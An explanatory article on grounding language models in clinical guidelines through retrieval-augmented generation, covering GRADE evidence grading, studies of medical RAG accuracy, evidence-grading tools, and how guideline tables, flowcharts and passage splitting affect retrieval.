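# Holding retrieval-augmented language models to clinical guidelines

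## What are clinical guidelines, and how can a language model look them up?

A clinical guideline is a document in which an expert panel reviews the evidence on a condition and recommends what to do for which patients. Doctors use guidelines to decide, for example, how long to give antibiotics for pneumonia. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer such questions too. A common way to make their answers more trustworthy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first searches a collection of medical documents and then writes from what it finds. Guidelines contain more than a list of instructions, and whether RAG can make a model follow a guideline depends partly on what the guideline contains.

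### From a single study to a recommendation

Clinical guidelines are part of evidence-based medicine, which Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Evidence based medicine*, defined as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in caring for individual patients. One obstacle they described was a lack of time to read. To keep up with the journals, a doctor in general medicine would have had to read 19 articles a day, every day of the year, but British consultants reported reading for well under an hour a week. Other people therefore have to do most of the reading, which they do in stages.

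Individual trials provide conflicting evidence on whether to give corticosteroids (anti-inflammatory drugs such as hydrocortisone) to people in hospital with pneumonia. *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (Jones, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), the American Thoracic Society's guideline on pneumonia that people catch outside hospital, describes one trial in which the drugs significantly reduced deaths and another in which they did not. Differences between the trials may explain the different results. For instance, the successful trial started treatment earlier and left out patients with influenza.

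A systematic review handles such disagreement by searching for every study that meets criteria fixed in advance and, where possible, pooling the results. The pneumonia review included 15 randomized trials. Overall, 6.1% of patients on corticosteroids died, compared with 9.1% of the others. Among the severely ill, the rates were 9.8% and 15.1%, or about one death prevented for every 17 patients treated (confidence interval 11 to 110). In nonsevere pneumonia, the difference in deaths could easily have been due to chance.

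As Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013) explain in the *GRADE Handbook*, reviewers normally stop after summarizing and rating the evidence, and a guideline panel then makes recommendations. The panel also considers matters that no trial settles, such as cost and how much patients mind the side effects. The pneumonia panel voted 15 to 1 to suggest corticosteroids in severe cases and unanimously recommended against them in nonsevere ones. The previous edition (2019) advised against routine use in both groups.

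Many kinds of organization issue guidelines. The main one in the United Kingdom is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body. In the United States, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centers, covers oncology. Germany's medical societies publish their guidelines through an umbrella association, the AWMF. Its highest class of guideline, S3, requires a systematic search for evidence and a formal consensus process. The S3 guideline on cancer of the oral cavity, which Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) used in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, is 156 pages long and involved 24 societies and organizations. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) gathered 3,418 guidelines from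 the preceding ten years, issued in nine countries and regions and by two international bodies, and extracted 32,155 recommendations from them.

A guideline gets its authority from the organizations that endorse it, and they don't always agree. The Infectious Diseases Society of America supplied half of the 18 experts on the pneumonia panel, then declined to endorse the guideline. *Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) Position Statement* (2025) accepts eight of the ten recommendations but objects to the advice to give antibiotics to certain patients who test positive for a respiratory virus.

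### Two grades for every recommendation

Most of what a guideline adds to a bare instruction is in its grades. The usual grading system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A working group of methodologists and clinicians has developed it since 2000, and more than 100 organizations endorse it. GRADE gives each recommendation two separate grades.

The first is the certainty of evidence (many guidelines write "quality of evidence"), which has four levels, from high to very low. In BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, Siemieniuk and Guyatt describe the procedure. Raters assess the evidence for each outcome, such as death or length of stay, separately. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. They lower the rating if the studies have flaws likely to bias them, the estimate is too imprecise,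 the studies contradict one another, the patients or treatments differ from those in the question, or unfavorable results have probably gone unpublished. Occasionally they raise it, for instance when an effect is very large. The overall rating is usually the lowest among the outcomes critical to the decision. The corticosteroid evidence came entirely from randomized trials but was rated low because the trials were inconsistent.

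The second grade is the strength of the recommendation, meaning how firmly the panel advises the action. A strong recommendation implies that nearly all informed patients would choose the action. A weak one, which many guidelines call conditional, implies that informed patients would make different choices, so doctor and patient need to decide together. Panels write "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for weak ones.

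Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, advises panels to make strong recommendations in general only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate. Schünemann and colleagues give an exception in each direction. Good trials show that staying on the blood thinner warfarin after a first unexplained clot prevents further clots but causes more bleeding. Patients weigh these effects differently, so a panel should make only a weak recommendation despite the high-quality evidence. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, no randomized trial has compared giving antibiotics quickly with giving them less quickly, yet panels would very likely make a strong recommendation to give them quickly. Similarly, the pneumonia panel advised strongly against corticosteroids in nonsevere cases on low-quality evidence, because the side effects are well established. A model that reported this advice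 as weak because the evidence was low-quality would misreport the guideline.

Rating evidence takes judgment, and Siemieniuk and Guyatt accept that two people can reasonably rate the same evidence differently. Guidelines also use different terms to grade their recommendations. The German oral cancer guideline, for example, uses A ("shall"), B ("should") and 0 ("may"), with a separate label for expert consensus where evidence is lacking.

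The pneumonia panel's recommendation on severe cases comes apart as follows:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults in hospital with severe community-acquired pneumonia |
| Action | Give systemic corticosteroids |
| Exception | Severe pneumonia caused by influenza |
| Grade | Conditional recommendation, low-quality evidence |

Each row depends on text elsewhere in the document. A separate table defines pneumonia as "severe" if the patient needs drugs to maintain blood pressure in septic shock, needs mechanical ventilation, or meets at least three of nine minor criteria, such as confusion or a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute. The introduction excludes patients with weakened immune systems from the guideline. Another table lists circumstances that weaken the suggestion, including pregnancy, uncontrolled diabetes and a delay of more than about 72 hours since the pneumonia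 became severe. The influenza exception is in a remark after the main sentence, and Jones and colleagues ask anyone quoting their recommendations to include the remarks.

### How a model looks something up

Yang, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine*, reduce the basic form of RAG to three steps: index, retrieve, generate.

Indexing happens once, before anyone asks a question. Software splits the corpus, the collection of documents the system will search, into passages of usually a few hundred words. It converts each passage into a long list of numbers, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and picks the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. Many systems also match the words themselves. How well the search works depends heavily on how the documents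 were prepared. Finally, the software gives the model the question and the best passages, and the model writes an answer from those passages, ideally citing each one.

Vollmer and colleagues built a system of this kind on the German oral cancer guideline. They split the text into passages of about 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with neighboring passages overlapping by 64 tokens, and gave the model the five highest-ranked passages for each question.

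Retrieval changes the text given to the model but leaves the model itself unchanged, so a hospital can replace an old guideline with a new one without retraining. For the same reason, retrieval doesn't force the model to use the passages or to use them properly.

A large model learns a great deal of medicine in training, but looking up guidelines is still useful, partly because its training text stops at some date. A model whose training ended in early 2025 would have learned the 2019 advice against routine corticosteroids for severe pneumonia, but could not have learned that the American Thoracic Society reversed it in July 2025.

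The other main reason is that a base model, the same model answering without retrieved passages, cannot reliably identify the source of a statement. Tan and colleagues gave eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 conversations in which a recommendation applied, and asked them to identify the recommendation and the guideline it came from. A second language model graded the responses, and clinicians who checked a sample substantially agreed with its grades. Depending on the model, the content was right for 71.1% to 89.6% of recommendations and the guideline title for 3.6% to 29.7%. Newer models may do better, but a doctor who wants to check a claim needs the document, and a retrieval system has a record of which passages it supplied.

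Yang and colleagues give two more reasons to use retrieval. Models hallucinate, meaning they invent statements or contradict the reference source, and retrieved text gives them a source to draw on. A general model also has no access to a hospital's own protocols. Yang and colleagues reviewed 251 medical RAG studies, of which 68 searched clinical guidelines and 90 searched the research literature.

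### Four things "following the guideline" can mean

Someone who claims that a model follows a guideline could be making any of these claims:

1. The search finds the recommendation that applies to the patient. Researchers often measure this with recall at k, which is how often the needed text is among the k passages that the search ranks highest.
2. The answer is faithful, meaning that the retrieved text supports it.
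3. The advice adheres to the guideline: it is what the applicable guideline recommends for this patient.
4. Where the advice departs from the guideline, the answer makes the departure explicit and gives a reason.

An answer can easily adhere to the guideline without being faithful to the retrieved passages, or the reverse. A base model can give adherent advice from memory, without searching, and a retrieval system can be perfectly faithful to the wrong passage. Faithfulness is also easier to check because it requires only the answer and the passages, so software can do much of the checking. Checking adherence requires the patient's details and the whole guideline, and usually a clinician to read both.

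The people who write guidelines insist on the fourth claim, though it may look like a loophole. Sackett and colleagues rejected "cookbook" medicine and wanted clinicians to judge whether a guideline fits the patient's condition and preferences before applying it. Jones and colleagues warn that nobody, including courts, should treat their recommendations as mandates, and they expect a sizable minority of patients to want something other than what the conditional ones recommend. So a model that never departed from the pneumonia guideline would be using it in a way its panel warned against. But if a model departs from it without saying so, the doctor can't tell whether the departure was a judgment or a mistake.

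Whether patients do better is a separate question from all four. Adherence can't help patients more than the recommendation itself does, and for corticosteroids in severe pneumonia the panel's estimate ranges from one death prevented per 11 patients to one per 110.

An invented case shows how the second and third claims differ. A 58-year-old woman arrives in hospital with pneumonia. She is confused and breathing 32 times a minute, and her X-ray shows infection in several lobes of the lungs. She meets three minor criteria, so her pneumonia is severe. Her influenza test is positive. Her doctor enters all this and asks whether to start corticosteroids.

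Suppose the corpus contains the press release announcing the guideline, and the search ranks it first. The American Thoracic Society's release, *Treatment with Antibiotics and Steroids in Adults with Pneumonia* (2025), gives the recommendation for severe pneumonia with both of its grades but omits the remark about influenza. The model replies that the society suggests systemic corticosteroids for adults in hospital with severe pneumonia, as a conditional recommendation based on low-quality evidence. The passage supports every word, so the answer passes a faithfulness check. It is still the wrong advice for her, because the panel excluded influenza from the recommendation, citing observational data that suggest harm.

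Removing press releases from the corpus would prevent that error, but not a second version in which the search returns the full recommendation and the model repeats the main sentence without the remark. The retrieved text would support everything in that answer, yet leaving out the remark would make it wrong.

Suppose the woman also has a severe asthma attack, which doctors commonly treat with corticosteroids. The panel's recommendation doesn't rule this out, since it covers only patients with no other established reason to take the drugs. An answer that advised corticosteroids could then be reasonable, provided it made clear that the suggestion to use them for severe pneumonia excludes influenza and that the asthma is the reason for treatment.

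## How do guidelines differ from the medical literature as a source to search?

In the pneumonia example, the search only had to find the right part of one guideline. Many medical systems search research articles instead, usually from PubMed, the main public index of biomedical papers, and that leaves the model with much more to do. An article reports what happened to one group of patients, whereas a recommendation already rests on a review of many articles and tells the doctor what to do, for whom and how firmly. If the corpus contains only articles, the model has to do the panel's work while the doctor waits. When experts do it, the systematic review alone takes 67 weeks on average, according to Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*

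The medical literature covers many questions that no guideline addresses, and it includes new trials before any guideline panel has considered them.

### What a search of the literature can return

Articles disagree with one another, as the two corticosteroid trials did, and several may report the same trial. For example, Cochrane, an international organization whose volunteers write systematic reviews, based a review of cholera vaccines on five trials that appeared in 12 records. A search that returns several reports of the same trial can make one finding look like several independent ones.

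Much of the evidence is also weak. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (2023) covers 13,440 bodies of evidence graded by Cochrane reviewers, who rated 14% as high quality and 54% as low or very low. An abstract may state its result just as plainly when the evidence is weak as when it is strong.

Journals sometimes retract articles after publication, and these should not be in the corpus. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 on the ten most cited retracted articles and five recently retracted ones, with five questions about each. The first questions asked for an overview of the topic and for relevant articles, and only later ones asked whether the journal had retracted the article. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted article without a warning in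 2 of its 15 topic overviews, and SciSpace did so in 8. ChatGPT 5 did best overall, answering all five questions correctly for 8 articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which their makers sell as research tools, did not do so for any article. The scoring was strict, in that calling a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong, but a doctor wouldn't learn of the retraction from such an answer.

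Asking the model to spot retracted work from memory doesn't help much. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile articles that journals had retracted before October 2023, well before the models' training data ended. The models answered that the article had not been retracted in 82% to 88% of cases, often on the grounds that nothing in the title or abstract indicated it. That is usually true, because a retraction leaves the original text as it was. Three articles in the comparison set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and given the full text, the models identified them as retracted in eight of nine attempts. It therefore makes sense to check the corpus against a list of retractions before the search and remove or label any matches.

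### Why text similarity doesn't favor the better source

The usual search ranks passages by how close their meaning is to that of the question, which is a reasonable guide to topic but a poor one to authority. If a doctor asks whether corticosteroids reduce deaths in severe pneumonia, the abstracts of two trials with different results can match the question about equally well, because both name the same disease, drug and outcome. A guideline's recommendation matches too, but it doesn't score higher for taking 15 trials into account. Study size, study design and a panel's judgment affect the score only through the meaning of the words in the passage.

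Articles also vastly outnumber recommendations. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) searched a corpus of 23.9 million PubMed articles, 29.9 million Wikipedia passages and 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines, so guidelines made up little more than 1% of it. If a search ranks text only by similarity, a recommendation competes with every abstract on the same subject.

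Two of their examples show what can go wrong. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and one model worked them into its answer. In the other example, OpenAI's GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose. The study examined how the body processes the drug, not which dose was safe. A reader would have more trouble noticing this error than the comic-book one, because the citation is real and on the right subject.

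### An expert evaluation, stage by stage

Kim and colleagues first posted their study in November 2025 and have since revised it. To find where retrieval fails, they tracked which passages the search found, which of those the model cited, and what the model then wrote. They surveyed 35 published medical RAG studies and built a typical system, which gave the model the 16 highest-ranked passages for each question.

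The test set had 200 questions, half from patients on an online consultation service and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, answered each question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. Each question had a list of "must-have" statements, single facts that an adequate answer has to include, with 1,924 statements across all the questions. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows made 80,482 judgments based on these lists and established medical knowledge. Those who graded the answers didn't know which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

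A retrieved passage was counted as relevant if it supported at least one must-have statement, even partly. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage among the 16. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. More of the passages were relevant for patients' questions (28.1%) than for exam questions (15.5%). Kim and colleagues point out that the facts needed for an answer, such as the finding that separates one diagnosis from another, may not resemble the question.

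Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant (41.3% for GPT-4o and 43.0% for Llama). GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama cited about a quarter. Some references matched no retrieved passage (11.1% of GPT-4o's and 34.5% of Llama's). Kim and colleagues searched for a sample of these and could not confirm that 13.3% of those from GPT-4o and 77.2% of those from Llama existed.

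With retrieval, the share of answers with no factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share that included every must-have statement also fell, by 2.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.0 points for Llama.

The drop from 68% to 62% is 12 answers out of 200, and the graders agreed only moderately on what was factual, so the study gives better evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to help than that it did harm. The more informative result is that coverage of must-have statements varied with what the search found and whether the model cited it. Where the search had found support for a statement and GPT-4o had cited it, coverage rose from 63.7% without retrieval to 66.8% with it. Where GPT-4o had not cited the support, coverage fell from 63.2% to 58.8%. Coverage also fell where the search had found no support, and the drop was large for Llama, from 46.7%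 to 39.4%. When the retrieved passages were about something else, the models apparently left out things they would have written without them.

Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the two weak stages. To improve the search, they first had the model answer the question without any passages, then used that answer and its reasoning as the search query. To keep irrelevant text away from the model, they trained a small filter on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgments and discarded the passages it rejected. They tested the result with nine models on 2,374 new questions from five sets of medical exam questions.

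| Model | Accuracy without retrieval (%) | Ordinary retrieval (%) | Repaired retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
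| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

Ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy for six of the nine models. The repaired version beat it every time, but its advantage over no retrieval shrank as the base model improved and disappeared for the two strongest, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4. On 1,278 case puzzles from the JAMA medical journals, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score by five points, and the repaired version lowered it by one.

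The repairs also had faults. Using the model's first answer as the query can reinforce a wrong guess. In one child's case, the model suspected parvovirus, so the search looked for parvovirus and did not retrieve evidence for the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis. When experts checked a sample of the JAMA cases, they found that 36.3% of the passages Llama-3.1-8B cited were still irrelevant.

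Even strong models still need guidelines. Kim and colleagues suggest that such models already know most of what exams and published cases test, so retrieved passages add little and can still mislead. But the study's test sets rarely depended on a recommendation that changed after the model's training or on a hospital's own protocol, neither of which a model can be assumed to know.

Searching a smaller, more authoritative corpus doesn't always improve accuracy. When Kim and colleagues limited the repaired search to textbooks, guidelines and the clinical reference StatPearls, accuracy on the JAMA cases fell, possibly because many of those cases ask for a diagnosis and guidelines mostly recommend what to do about a known one. On ordinary exam questions, a curated corpus can help a weak model. In *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*,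 Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026) searched only textbooks and raised a small medical model's accuracy from 55.5% to 59.1% with plain retrieval, and to 60.5% with query rewriting and re-ranking.

### Making the search respect authority

Kim and colleagues trained a filter to detect whether a passage contains the needed information, but not whether its source is trustworthy. Other developers have tried to add a check for trustworthiness.

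Some systems rank articles by the kind of study they report. *Med-R²* (2025) assigns each document one of nine evidence levels and re-ranks the search results accordingly. *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) retrieves 15 PubMed articles for a question and scores each one on a seven-level scale of publication types, with a bonus for recent work. A language model then assesses the study's methods, such as whether patients were randomized, and how closely its patients, treatment and outcomes match the case. With this ranking, the small model Llama-3.0-8B answered 44.0% of 300 exam questions correctly in its best setting, compared with 38.7% with no articles and 32.6% with articles selected without regard to quality. The models tested are weak by current standards, and the experiment doesn't show whether a strong one would gain.

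META-RAG also has the language model label each article as supporting or opposing each possible answer, then drops articles that add a lot to the disagreement unless their reliability score is high. A guideline panel would object to this step. The pneumonia panel kept the conflicting corticosteroid trials and rated the evidence low because they disagreed. Removing the less reliable dissenting articles before the model answers could produce a clearer answer but hide the reason for doubt.

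*ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a system that avoids the problem of ranking articles by searching a single guideline, the American Diabetes Association's 2025 standards of care. Software splits the guideline into recommendations, tables of diagnostic criteria and explanatory text, and people check the result against the original. When a question arrives, a language model picks the relevant section. The system then supplies that section's recommendations first, then its tables, then its explanatory text, regardless of how similar each is to the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal present this order as following the hierarchy of evidence, but it depends on the type of content. Although each recommendation keeps its evidence grade, one with weak support still comes before any table.

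ClinicBot answered 19 of 30 questions about diabetes fully correctly, 10 correctly but incompletely, and one incorrectly. The reported accuracy of 96% includes the incomplete answers. No ordinary retrieval system was tested on the same questions, so we can't tell what the ordering contributed.

ClinicBot's worked example contains an error. The patient is a 45-year-old man with a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL. The system puts the most authoritative text first and retrieves the correct recommendation, which defines prediabetes as 100 to 125 mg/dL, but it then answers that 130 indicates prediabetes. That value is in the range for diabetes, which starts at 126. ClinicBot has a check that rejects any threshold that doesn't exactly match the guideline, but the short answer quotes no threshold, so the check doesn't flag the error.

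### Can a program grade the evidence itself?

OpenEvidence, whose medical search engine has more than 690,000 verified US physicians as users, works mainly from published literature. It previously explained its citations with labels that marked a source as highly relevant, from a top journal or less than a year old, according to its *New feature why was this source cited*. None of these labels measures the quality of the evidence. In July 2026 the company added EvidenceGrade, which grades the evidence behind an answer from A to D, or U if it can't assign a grade. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, the system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance, and weighs study design, precision, agreement between sources and how directly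 they bear on the question. An A means the best study designs achievable for the question, a B means suitable designs with notable limitations, a C usually means weaker sources such as expert opinion, and a D means little more than case reports or laboratory work.

OpenEvidence (2026) describes the method as building on GRADE. However, GRADE rates a whole body of evidence, and a search returns only part of it. A reader can tell some of what GRADE considers from a single article, including whether the researchers randomized patients and how wide the confidence interval is. But a reader can't tell from one trial whether other trials contradict it, or whether someone ran an unfavorable trial and never published it.

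Even the visible part is hard for a program to judge. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), language models matched Cochrane's overall verdict on a trial's risk of bias 57.5% of the time on one version of the question and 70% on another. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (2025) found agreement with human reviewers well above chance, though below the roughly 80% that the most consistent pairs of humans reach. Human reviewers often disagree too, so these results are not as bad as they look. Thelwall's side experiment is more worrying. When he asked models whether published articles contained clear errors of method, one model reported such errors in 97% to 100% of the articles, depending on the journal, so its answers can't separate good studies from bad ones.

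EvidenceGrade looks at a set of papers, so it can compare them. But the set contains only the papers the search ranked highest, and agreement among them shows little about the ones it missed. Detecting inconsistency seems hard to automate even with the full set. EvidenceGRADEr, a tool trained on Cochrane's graded reviews, scored 0.78 out of 1 at detecting risk of bias and only 0.31 at detecting inconsistency, according to *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (2026). The same review describes another tool that was 90% accurate on a similar measure, though the two results aren't directly comparable.

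Polzak and colleagues tested most directly whether a language model can do the reviewers' job. They took 284 conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies the reviewers had used, in full or as abstracts, so the models did not have to search for evidence. The models had to decide whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, got 62.4% right. It scored 92.5% when every study on its own pointed to the reviewers' conclusion and 41.2% when none did. The models were worst at recognizing an uncertain effect and tended to give a definite answer.

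Polzak and colleagues also told the models to summarize each study's design and population and to grade its evidence before answering, but the models still lacked skepticism toward weak studies. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better. Still, the test was easier than EvidenceGrade's task, since the models were given the right studies.

The letter A also mixes up the strength of a recommendation with the certainty of its evidence, because a current guideline with a strong recommendation can earn one, according to Fierce Healthcare. The pneumonia panel, for example, strongly advised against corticosteroids in nonsevere cases but rated the evidence low. An A for that advice would wrongly suggest to the doctor that the evidence is good. A search over guidelines can avoid this by showing both of the panel's grades as written. OpenEvidence's announcement gives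 no figures on how often its letters match experts' ratings.

The GRADE Working Group is automating GRADE more cautiously than OpenEvidence. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz et al., 2026) describes the group's official tool, GRADErater, which is still under evaluation. It applies explicit decision rules to a meta-analysis, the pooled result of a systematic review, and a person oversees the rating. Because it starts only after reviewers have collected the studies, it is slower than EvidenceGrade and can't help with questions for which no one has pooled the evidence. OpenEvidence says it built EvidenceGrade for those questions, and calls the current version a starting point.

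## How must a guideline be prepared so that a model can find the right passage?

A search over guidelines can show both of the panel's grades only if they stay attached to the recommendation when the document is prepared. Most guidelines are PDFs, which mainly record where each character goes on the page and often don't record which words form a heading, a table row or a footnote. Software has to recover the text, cut it into passages, index them and rank them for each question, and the later steps rarely repair earlier mistakes.

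Vollmer and colleagues published the code, passages and search logs of their system for the German oral cancer guideline, so anyone can follow each step. A program extracted the text of the PDF and split it along the document's structure into overlapping passages of about 400 tokens. It indexed every passage twice, once by meaning and once by its words, and merged the two rankings for each question. A second model re-scored the top 20 passages, and the language model received the best five. Recall at 5 was 92%, measured against a list of correct sections that the team drew up itself.

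They also gave one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the correct section instead of having it search. An automated judge rated the model's accuracy at 4.96 out of 5 with that section and 4.44 when it relied on the search. So even with a single guideline to search, imperfect retrieval reduced accuracy somewhat.

### Getting tables and flowcharts off the page

Plain text extraction works for paragraphs, but it can turn a table into a run of numbers without column headings, and a flowchart into a list of box labels without the arrows that show which patients go where. Guidelines use tables and flowcharts for some of their most specific advice, such as doses, drug interactions and the order of cancer treatments.

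*Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models* (Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on how much a guideline's format matters. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo successively cleaner versions of the 2020 hepatitis C guideline from the European Association for the Study of the Liver. Two hepatologists wrote ten questions on the main text, five on the tables and five patient cases. The model answered each question five times, and the hepatologists graded the answers without knowing which version the model had used.

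| What the model received | All answers correct (%) | Main text (%) | Tables (%) | Patient cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43 | 62 | 28 | 20 |
| Raw text from the PDF | 67 | 86 | 44 | 52 |
| Cleaned text, tables as spreadsheet files | 78 | 90 | 60 | 72 |
| Consistent headings, tables as written lists | 90 | 90 | 96 | 84 |
| The same, plus instructions on how to read it | 99 | 100 | 96 | 100 |

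The fourth row combines two changes, new headings and new tables. The score on main-text questions stayed at 90% while the score on table questions rose from 60% to 96%, so the new tables probably account for most of the improvement. Adding 54 worked examples to the final version didn't help. The study is small, with 20 questions on one guideline, and the model is now old. Its advantage is that the model and the questions stayed the same while the document changed.

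Kresevic and colleagues converted the tables by hand, because GPT-4 extracted the right information from table images only 16% of the time. Software can now do much of this work. *From PDF to Evidence* (Lin and Du, 2026) processed 26 guidelines in English and Chinese, 3,619 pages in all, with a model that labels each heading, paragraph and table in a page image. A second model transcribed flowcharts into boxes and arrows. *PathWISE* (2026) describes a similar step for cancer pathways. A vision model records each box's text, position and type (a criterion, a decision or an action) and each arrow's start and end. The result must fit a strict format before any other software uses it. This kind of graph can also be a first step toward turning a guideline into code.

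Flowcharts remain hard to retrieve. Lin and Du transcribed them for only one guideline, from the NCCN. The search ranked the exact element in the top five for two of the 15 questions that depended on a flowchart. One question, about short-term insulin for newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, depended on an untranscribed figure in a Chinese guideline, and the right result ranked 67th. ColPali, a tool that searches images of the pages instead of their text, found the right page in its top five for 49.7% of all 199 questions, compared with 87.9% for Lin and Du's text-based method.

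A structured format is better than a PDF where the publisher offers one. NICE supplies its guidelines in XML, which labels headings, lists and tables, and NCCN licenses structured data. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, downloaded 300 NICE guidelines in XML.

Even then, a model can misread a guideline's layout. NICE's thyroid guideline advises considering two blood tests for adults with suspected pituitary disease and for children and young people, and lists the two groups as bullet points. A sentence below the list adds a third test for both groups if the first result is low. The automated judge that Lewis and colleagues used took this sentence to apply only to children, and marked down an answer that had correctly included adults. A model that made the same mistake while writing an answer would leave out a test for adults.

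### Where to cut

The simplest method cuts the text after a fixed number of characters or tokens, regardless of content. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* reports that cutting a heavily formatted textbook this way produced clipped phrases and leftover page headers. The search found the right text for eight of ten test questions, and for all ten after the researchers cut the book by meaning. Sultana and colleagues also cut their medical textbooks at a fixed length, and in preliminary runs the model did about as well as it did without retrieval.

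Splitting a guideline in the wrong place can reverse its advice. Suppose a split falls just after the sentence suggesting corticosteroids for severe pneumonia. The remark that excludes influenza then starts the next passage, where it may not mention corticosteroids by name, and the search could easily return one passage without the other. The recommendation's grade can be separated from it in the same way. Repeating the last 64 tokens of each passage at the start of the next can keep a short remark with its sentence. This overlap doesn't help with the criteria that define "severe", because they are in a table elsewhere in the document.

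Long passages reduce this problem but can combine recommendations for different patients. A passage that contains the pneumonia panel's opposite recommendations for severe and nonsevere cases matches a question about either group, and the model has to pick the right one. Lewis and colleagues cut at headings, split anything over 600 tokens and merged pieces under 200 tokens with their neighbors. The merging avoids fragments, but it could join two short recommendations meant for different patients. One compromise is to search short passages for precision and then give the model the longer passage around the match. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) calls this "small2big".

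A year later, the hepatitis C group divided the reformatted guideline into single sentences, blocks of 512 tokens, or paragraphs marked by hand (Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues, 2025, *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation*). They then measured how similar the model's answers were to hepatologists' answers. Answers scored 81% to 90% with paragraphs, 60% to 78% with fixed blocks and 55% to 70% with sentences. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because an answer can closely resemble an expert's and still get the drug wrong. Kresevic and colleagues had found that such similarity scores didn't track experts' grades once the model had the guideline.

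Hepatologists who had no part in writing the guideline judged 60% of the model's answers accurate when it received only the best-matching paragraph and 93.3% when it received ten. Graders who had helped write the guideline saw a smaller difference, 81.7% against 91.7%, which could be chance. In 25 invented patient cases, the model named every suitable drug regimen and no unsuitable one 24% of the time without the guideline, 58% with one paragraph and 76% with ten. The right regimen depends on the virus type, the state of the liver and kidneys, and the patient's other drugs, and a guideline rarely covers all of these in one paragraph.

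*Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* (Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues, 2025), a Mayo Clinic study, varied only how the source text was split into passages. It used textbook chapters on nose surgery and 30 common questions about recovery, and doctors graded the answers. The "adaptive" method starts a new passage when the next sentence changes topic or the passage reaches 500 words, and adds a short generated heading. With this method, 87% of answers were accurate, compared with 50% for passages of up to 1,000 characters. In pilot runs, passage limits under 300 words separated instructions from their timing and exceptions.

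That comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the better cuts. A thousand characters is only about 160 words, and the model received five passages with either method, so the adaptive method could give it up to three times as much text. Some of the gain may come from the extra text and some from the headings.

Lin and Du compared cutting methods on actual guidelines. They built four kinds of passage:

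- a heading with the paragraphs under it
- a single table row with its column headings attached
- a single step of a flowchart
- a paragraph that contains a recommendation or an evidence grade, with its section heading

For questions answered by a table, storing page elements in longer sections with their context put the exact element in the top five 74.7% of the time, compared with 50.6% when each element was stored alone. A dose is much easier to find when the drug name and treatment schedule are next to it. For questions answered by ordinary text, the longer sections did worse, 43.6% against 53.5%, because they diluted the sentence that mattered. One recommendation on chemotherapy after surgery, stored inside a long section, ranked 22nd.

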